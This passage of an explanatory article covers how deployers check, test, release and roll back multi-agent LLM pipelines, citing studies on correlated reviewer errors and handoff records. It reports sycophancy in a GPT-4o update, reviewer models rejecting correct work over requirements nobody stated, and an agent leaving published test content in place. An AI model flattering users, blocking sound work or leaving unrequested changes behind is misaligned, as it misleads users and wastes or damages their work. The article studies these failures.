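| Separate critic, four designs | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 3.9 to 6.6 points | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

In one case, a coding agent wrote a program that passed all of its own tests. A critic then tried a subtraction with a negative result and found a minus sign in a field that could not hold one. The agent reproduced the fault and fixed it. Checks can also do damage. Another agent, asked to recheck a website deployment, published test content and did not remove it.

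People are still the best judges of some things, such as whether a conclusion would mislead the client. They should see the disputed claim beside its source. A reviewer who gets only a fluent two-page briefing is in much the same position as GPT-4o in the Boeing example.

### Why a second model may share the mistake

A reviewer adds information only when it can be right where the first agent was wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the 60% figure cited earlier for how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Random choice would have given 33%. On a second set of multiple-choice questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

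Newer models show the same pattern. In Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the models judged which of two answers was better. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. For their main group of ten, built from five small open models with two prompts each, $\bar\rho$ was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were individually far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three together were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

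Correlated errors can make review much less effective in a chain of agents. Suppose the analyst and the reviewer each get 8% of cases wrong. If their errors were independent, the reviewer would be right in 92% of the cases the analyst got wrong. With a correlation of 0.56, the reviewer would be right in only about 40% of them.

More independence does not always lead to better decisions. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weak ones, the larger group's errors overlapped much less, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Changing the type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and general language models tended to be wrong on the same cases, so combining them improved results little.

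In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 30 documents and programs written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, which still left more than four in ten undetected. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. The mixed pair was also among the best of several possible combinations of runs. A program decided which errors each review had found, and nobody had audited it by hand.

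Choosing a reviewer model from another company is reasonable when the quality is similar, but I would give more weight to what the reviewer can see and do. The critic that helped Zhang's coding agents came from the same model family as two of the agents, but it could run the program. A reviewer of market briefings should likewise be able to open the filings and repeat the calculation.

Agreement between agents is weak evidence that an answer is correct if they all read the same source. Kurni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that a large majority can reflect one bad source. A deployer that checks only close votes will miss these cases, so it should also check a few unanimous answers at random.

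### The harm done by false rejections

Reviewers also reject good work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes models that rejected correct programs and gave confident reasons, often citing requirements that nobody had stated. An agent that follows such a review will make its work worse.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) measured what happened after a reviewer rejected a model's answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad maths problems and solved 52. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each answer, and Gemini revised the rejected ones once.

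| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Repaired | Spoiled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b, from another company | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52 |

The reviewer that found the most errors did not help the most. Self-review rejected 18 right answers, but only three became wrong because Gemini kept its original answer in the other 15 cases. The weakest reviewer changed nothing and doubled the number of tokens. Of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, 16% were unreadable and counted as acceptances, which may partly explain its low rate of false rejections.

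False rejections matter more when the agent is usually right. If the agent's accuracy before review is $q$, and the review step has a repair rate of $b$ and a harm rate of $h$, the review raises accuracy only if

$$(1-q)\,b > q\,h.$$

For self-review, $b$ was 9/48 and $h$ was 3/52. At those rates, self-review raises the accuracy of an agent that is right half the time but lowers it for one that is right more than about 76% of the time. An agent that is right 95% of the time would drop to about 90%. The rates would probably change on easier problems, so a deployer should measure them on its own tasks.

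Rejected work also takes people's time. Suppose the chain handles 3,000 tasks a day, 95% of the researcher's outputs are correct, and a person spends three minutes on each rejection. A reviewer that rejects 2% of correct outputs creates about three hours of unnecessary work a day. One that rejects 35% creates about 50 hours, and the people checking its rejections will soon approve everything because they spend all day approving good work.

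The checking programs themselves can be faulty. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that models had written to check agents' work. Between 88% and 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every output for their task. A deployer can catch most such faults by running each new check on a few outputs that people have confirmed are right.

### What each handoff should carry

Many checks are possible only if the next agent receives more than the answer. For a revenue figure, the researcher's record might look like this:

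| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Revenue was $48.2 million in the year to December 2025 |
| Source | Annual report, page 31, with a copy of the table row |
| Status | Copied from the source; no second check yet |
| Doubt | A footnote gives $45.9 million without the division sold in May |
| Version | Model name, instructions version 14, search tool version, date and time |

The analyst then adds the formula for each growth rate and cites the figures it used. The writer attaches the relevant records to each factual sentence. The reviewer receives the draft, the records and access to the filings, so it can trace "sudden stagnation" to a row in a table.

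In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tested whether claims keep their meaning better when agents pass on a record of each claim's source, evidence, support status and history. They sent claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted through five agents, each of which wrote a summary for the next. When all five agents ran on the same model, 62.7% of claims still had their original meaning at the end if the agents passed on plain text, compared with 97.0% if they passed on the record. In a chain of five different models, the record raised the figure from 31.3% to 95.7%.

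These were small models performing an artificial task, and passing a claim along unchanged does not make it more accurate. The agents also damaged the records. In the mixed chain, the fourth model returned a complete and correct record only 64.6% of the time. Ordinary software should therefore store the record and attach it to the message, so that no model has to copy it.

Doubt needs particular care because it is easily lost in rewriting, as with the 105,000-unit forecast. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) takes its title from this problem. Adding a score such as "70% confident" is of limited help because, as *LProp* (2026) argues, a score alone leaves out the alternatives that a later agent would need to revise the answer. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) adds that a score can be passed on without its connection to what it qualifies. If the analyst receives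 five figures and one score, it can't tell which figure is doubtful. It can see what to resolve if it instead receives "either $48.2 million or $45.9 million, depending on the sold division".

If someone later finds that the researcher's reasoning has declined, the deployer needs the version field to tell which briefings contain bad figures.

### Where to spend a limited budget

Checking everything with a model is expensive. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, found that a single check could cost up to 53 times as much as the step it checked. To decide where checks were worthwhile, they planted faults at every step of more than 100 workflows. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Later agents often repaired faults in the middle. Steps that combined several inputs were also more vulnerable.

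This seems to conflict with the advice to concentrate on the first handoff. But Singh and Pawar planted every error in the researcher's output, so their results don't measure how much damage the writer's own mistakes do. An early check can't catch those mistakes because the writer makes them later.

The next table compares checks on the market-briefing chain. It uses the earlier example rates, with the analyst and the writer each spoiling 8% of correct inputs and repairing 15% of wrong ones. The costs and catch rates are invented. Each row shows one check used alone, assuming that every error it catches gets fixed and that it never rejects correct work.

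| Check | Cost per briefing | Errors caught | Cost per briefing saved, researcher 95% right | Researcher 85% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the researcher's figures with filings | $0.05 | 80% | $2.11 | $0.70 |
| Recalculate the analyst's results | $0.01 | Half of the analyst's own errors | $0.34 | $0.38 |
| Compare the draft with filings | $0.20 | 60% | $1.95 | $1.45 |
| Have a person review every draft | $5.00 | 80% | $37 | $27 |

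Recalculation is worthwhile in either case. While the researcher agent is working normally, checking the draft is slightly more cost-effective than checking the researcher's figures, because most wrong briefings come from mistakes by later agents. Even a perfect check of the figures would raise final accuracy only from 83% to 86%. Once the researcher declines, checking its figures becomes twice as cost-effective as checking the draft. A deployer should therefore shift its checking budget toward an agent's output when monitoring shows that the agent has got worse.

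Human review of every draft makes sense only if a wrong briefing costs more than about $30. For most products, it would be better for reviewers to see only the drafts that another check has flagged, all briefings with unusually high stakes, and a small random sample.

### When to retry, stop or ask a person

A check needs to be able to pause the work, because detecting an error does not ensure that agents act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of the failed runs it examined, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. The message-checking layer that Xie and colleagues tested had the same weakness when it could not block false claims.

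A retry works best when the agent learns exactly what was wrong. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* describes software that returned flagged runs to an earlier point and told the agent where the error was. The overall success rate rose from 52% to 73%, without spoiling any correct runs. Sending the faulty step to a calculator did not clearly beat an ordinary retry. In *COCO*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2025) similarly give the agent its failed output, a diagnosis and instructions for fixing it, then allow one corrected attempt.

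A check that has the right value should supply it. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) describes a detector that found nearly all the errors of one kind but could not supply the right values. Only 46% of the flagged answers were right after the model tried again, because it often replaced one wrong value with another. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that when agents rejected a wrong answer while debating or correcting themselves, the new answer was also wrong 53% to 94% of the time.

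Repeated retries have a further problem. Suppose 80% of tasks are easy, and the agent gets 95% of the easy tasks right but only 20% of the hard ones. The check passes 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the agent tries again after each rejection.

| Attempt | Share of all tasks that pass at this attempt | Share of those answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| First | 84% | 90% |
| Second | 11% | 70% |
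| Third | 3% | 47% |

By the third attempt, most of the remaining tasks are hard, and the agent has had three chances to produce a wrong answer that passes the check. One retry is a sensible default. After that, the agent should stop and report which check failed, as Afoud and Wu recommend, so that the surrounding software doesn't treat a guess as a finished answer.

For the market-briefing chain, the rules might be:

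| Situation | Action |
|---|---|
| A field is missing or a calculation is wrong | Retry once, naming the fault |
| A figure differs from the filing | Insert the filing's figure and rerun the later agents |
| The researcher can't find a source | Leave the claim out and tell the reader about the gap |
| Two reliable sources disagree | Ask a person before the analyst starts |
| The second attempt also fails | Ask a person |

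The question to the person should be narrow. They can answer "Should revenue include the division sold in May?" in a minute, but if asked to review the briefing, they would take much longer and may not mention the division.

Waiting for checks slows the chain. Ro and colleagues let later agents start while a check was still running and discarded their work if the check failed, which cut total time by up to 49%. That is fine for a draft, since discarding it wastes only some tokens. If the next step sends the briefing to a client or places an order, the chain should wait for the check.

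## Releasing changes and reversing a decline

Many of the faults that Anthropic and OpenAI found began with a deliberate change, such as a new default setting or an extra line of instructions. Checks at handoffs stop some of the errors that follow, but it is cheaper to catch a bad change before release. A deployer can put any change to a model, instruction or tool through six steps:

1. Write down the requirements before seeing any results. For the market-briefing chain, these might be that every figure has a source and that the share of correct briefings falls by no more than two points.
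2. Run a regression test, in which the old and new versions do the same fixed tasks several times.
3. Run the new version silently beside the old one. It gets copies of live requests, but customers see only the old version's answers.
4. Give the new version a small, random share of live traffic.
5. Wait at that share long enough for slow faults to appear, then raise it in stages.
6. Follow a rollback rule, also written in advance, that states which results end the release and who can end it without asking anyone.

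If both the old and new versions of an agent place an order during a silent run, the customer gets two deliveries, so the silent copy needs stand-in tools that record an order without placing it. Conversations are also hard to copy, because a customer's second message responds to the old version's first answer and the new version has to continue from replies it did not write. Since a model's own earlier replies can make its later ones worse, a silent run may miss faults that build up over a long session.

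A small live release can reveal those faults while limiting the harm. If the old version gets 80% of tasks right and the new one only 75%, the deployer needs about 420 graded results from the new version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If the new version handles 5% of 3,000 daily tasks, collecting those results takes three days and causes about 20 extra wrong answers. A full release would cause 450 in that time. With a 1% share, the test would take two weeks.

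The waiting period depends on the slowest fault that the deployer wants to catch. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 appeared only after an hour of inactivity, and engineers may take a week to revert a bad code change.

Rollback works only if the old version still exists and can read whatever the new version has saved. Deployers should try rolling back before they need to. If the provider is about to retire the old model, deployers need a second model that has already passed the tests.

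### Requirements that can hold back an update

*Test Before You Deploy*, published in April 2026, sets out a three-part framework for deployers whose provider may change a model without notice. A "production contract" lists measurable rules for the system's behaviour. A test suite groups tasks by type of risk. A "compatibility gate" compares each group's results with the contract and holds the update for review if any group falls short.

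In the paper's example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its tests on database code, produce the right format every time and commit no security violations. A high score on database code can't make up for a security violation. After a failure, the deployer adapts the prompt, changes the workflow or switches to a fallback, then tests again.

A 100% pass requirement is hard to apply to a system whose answers vary. Suppose a new version gets the format wrong in 0.5% of replies, and the deployer runs 50 formatting tasks three times each. There is a 53% chance that at least one of the 150 replies will be wrong and the version will be blocked. Even if all 150 are right, the true failure rate could be as high as 2%. It is therefore sensible to review a version after a single failure rather than reject it automatically, and to have ordinary software check the format of every live reply.

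In a small manual trial, the researchers ran 25 prompts on seven Claude models through the public website, which does not give fixed version names. They found changes that could break the next program in a chain without making the content wrong, such as Opus 4.5 wrapping its output in extra metadata. But they chose their thresholds by intuition, and they list how to set them properly as an open problem. If the provider has already updated a model under the same name, a gate can warn of the change but can't block it.

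### The same average with different failures

Separate requirements for each group matter because an average can stay level while many tasks break. Commey tested changes to the instructions of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, on 30 tasks of each of three types:

| Tasks passed | Original prompt | General rules added | Fully rewritten system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details in a strict format | 4 | 22 | 30 |
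| Answering from documents, with citations | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Following instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Total out of 90 | 50 | 48 | 65 |

The general rules barely changed the total, but at least 17 document tasks that had passed now failed. The full rewrite raised the total by 15 but still broke at least ten of them. Commey ran each task once, and the document check looked for citation marks and expected words but didn't verify every claim. On Llama 3 8B, the same general rules raised the document score from 19 to 22. A deployer who switches models should therefore retest the instructions, even if nobody has edited them.

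An update can also break some tasks and improve others of the same type. Echterhoff and colleagues, cited in *Test Before You Deploy*, call the newly broken tasks negative flips. In the next example, the old and new versions each get 800 of 1,000 tasks right. The deployer also runs the old version twice, because some results flip by chance.

| | Old version, then old version again | Old version, then new version |
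|---|---|---|
| Right, then wrong | 25 | 70 |
| Wrong, then right | 25 | 70 |
| Score both times | 80% | 80% |

The new version broke roughly 45 more tasks than chance would explain. At 3,000 tasks a day, about 135 customer tasks that used to work now fail. Another 135 start working, but that is unlikely to reassure the customers whose tasks fail. Engineers should read the newly broken tasks, rerun them several times, and decide whether any should block the release.

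On live requests nobody knows the right answers in advance, so the deployer can't count negative flips. It can still find the cases where the versions behave differently. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define the disagreement rate between version $t$ and the next as

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\bigl[g_t(x) \ne g_{t+1}(x)\bigr].$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the kind of outcome that version $t$ produces for request $x$, such as answering, declining, passing the question to a person or authorising an action. If two versions of the tax assistant produce different kinds of outcome for 90 of 2,000 requests, the disagreement rate is 4.5%, and an accountant can read those 90 instead of all 2,000. The new version might, for example, answer questions about penalties that the old one referred to a person. That may be an improvement, but somebody should decide whether to allow it.

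Abbas and colleagues point out that this measure misses changes in an answer's content. If one version gives the right tax allowance and the other gives the wrong one, the measure counts them as agreeing because both answered. A program can also compare the figures, and the accountant should read a random sample of the apparent agreements, since both versions may be wrong. *RADE* is a conceptual paper with no experiments, so it offers no evidence of how many faults disagreements would reveal.

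### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A faulty update can pass its tests if none of them measures the fault. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update. The offline tests generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users who are given it with those of other users. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy, although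 OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the users' reactions and went ahead, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial had a weakness that more users would not have fixed. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the new version's training signals, and it also used such ratings as one of its measures in A/B tests. If people tend to reward agreement, training on their ratings makes a model more agreeable, and that change then looks like a success in the trial. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement, likewise attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

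OpenAI also believes that several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone. Testing each change separately would therefore not have been enough.

The testers were right this time, but the public doesn't hear about releases that went well despite a tester's unease. The best response to a vague doubt is to run another test. Here, reviewers could have given both versions a few hundred messages containing a mistaken belief or a rash plan, and counted how often each version endorsed it. OpenAI now says it will block a release over behaviour problems based on testers' judgements, even when A/B tests look good.

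Engineers began the withdrawal late on Sunday 27 April by changing the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. They started the full rollback on Monday, and it took about 24 hours.

### Testing an upgrade in the whole chain

Improving one agent can make the whole chain less accurate. Suppose a new model raises the researcher's accuracy from 95% to 97% but lays out figures differently. The analyst now handles only 88% of the correct figures properly, down from 92%, and still repairs 15% of the wrong ones. The chain's overall accuracy falls from about 88% to 86%.

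| | Researcher's accuracy | Analyst's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Old researcher | 95% | 88.2% |
| New researcher | 97% | 85.8% |

A test of the researcher alone would show a two-point gain, even though the analyst's output got 2.4 points worse. Even a 1.6-point fall in how well the analyst handles correct figures would cancel the gain.

Longer output can cause the same kind of trouble. If the new researcher writes three pages where the old one wrote half a page, the harness may cut off the end, where the footnotes are. A change in confidence is harder to notice. The analyst may have instructions to recheck any figure the researcher marks as doubtful. If the new researcher is usually right and seldom expresses doubt, the analyst will seldom recheck, and the remaining errors will pass through.

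Abbas and colleagues give another example, a router that sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger model. It may predict well on average which model people would prefer, yet send the few most dangerous requests to the cheap one.

The regression test should run the complete chain twice on the same tasks, once with the old version of the agent and once with the upgrade, keep everything else the same, and grade the final output. It should also compare the length of the handoff messages, the number of empty fields, and how often the agent expresses doubt. If two agents are due for an upgrade, the deployer should test each one alone and then both together.

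### What to do when an alarm sounds

Some faults will get through anyway. In this example, the briefing company changes the researcher's model, instructions and search tool on Monday morning, and its monitor signals a decline on Thursday afternoon.

Engineers first check that the measured decline is real by running fresh tasks, regrading the judge's reference set and confirming that the grading software counts failures properly. They also stop all other releases so that nothing else changes while they investigate. If wrong briefings have serious consequences, they should save the logs and settings, then roll back at once without waiting for an explanation, because undoing a harmless change usually does little harm.

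Next they split the results by region, product, session length and type of task to find the affected group. For example, the overall success rate may have fallen from 80% to 70% only because the rate for briefings on foreign companies, which make up 20% of requests, dropped from 80% to 30%.

The engineers can now test the three changes on 200 foreign-company tasks, putting back one old component at a time:

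| Version tested | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Everything new | 30% |
| Old model, the rest new | 31% |
| Old instructions, the rest new | 33% |
| Old search tool, the rest new | 78% |
| Everything old | 80% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about six points, so the search tool accounts for nearly all of the fall. If reversing each change on its own had not helped, the changes might have done harm only in combination. The engineers would then restore the old version of everything and add the changes back one by one. In a chain of agents, they first need to find which agent to examine, for example by running the current agents on saved inputs.

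The company controls the search tool, so it can restore the old one. When the fault lies with the provider, a deployer may have to switch to another region, a pinned version or a different model that has passed the tests. It can also send the affected requests to people for a few days. The company needs to reroute only the foreign-company briefings.

Rollback fixes future briefings but doesn't correct those already produced. The company has to look for errors from Monday's release onward, since the faulty tool was in use for three days before the alarm. At 3,000 tasks a day, the company produced about 9,900 briefings in that time. Because it knows which group was affected, it needs to recheck only about 1,980 of them, of which roughly 990 are wrong because of the fault. It should begin with those that clients have received or acted on.

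If each handoff carried a record of its sources and versions, a program can list every briefing that used a figure from the faulty tool. Correcting the figure and rerunning the later agents is better than editing the finished text, because the writer may have invented a reason for the wrong number. The wrong figures must also be removed from archives, caches and agents' notes, where the restored researcher could retrieve them again.

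Finally, the company adds foreign-company tasks to the test set and runs them on both the faulty and the restored versions. If the faulty version passes, the new tasks don't test for the fault. The company should also record why the release test missed the fault. The old set may have contained only two foreign companies. If so, it is worth checking whether other groups have as few tasks.

### Legal duties and official guidance

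The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and use it to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. They need a written monitoring plan, and the effort should be proportionate to the risk. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could include other agents in a chain.

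Under the Act, a "provider" is the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's model would usually be the provider of that tool. High-risk systems include those used for hiring or credit scoring and those that act as safety components in certain regulated products. The duty would not cover most coding assistants and market-briefing services.

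Article 72 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 but has no practical effect yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk and nobody has to carry out the duties that depend on them, according to a European Commission presentation on the draft law reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). The Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

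Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so a large upgrade could bring an old system under the Act. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

A non-binding report by Rao and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology divides monitoring into six categories. Spoiled Lunch's *NIST Maps the Hard Parts of Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* (2026) lists them as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. According to the report, practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring methods.
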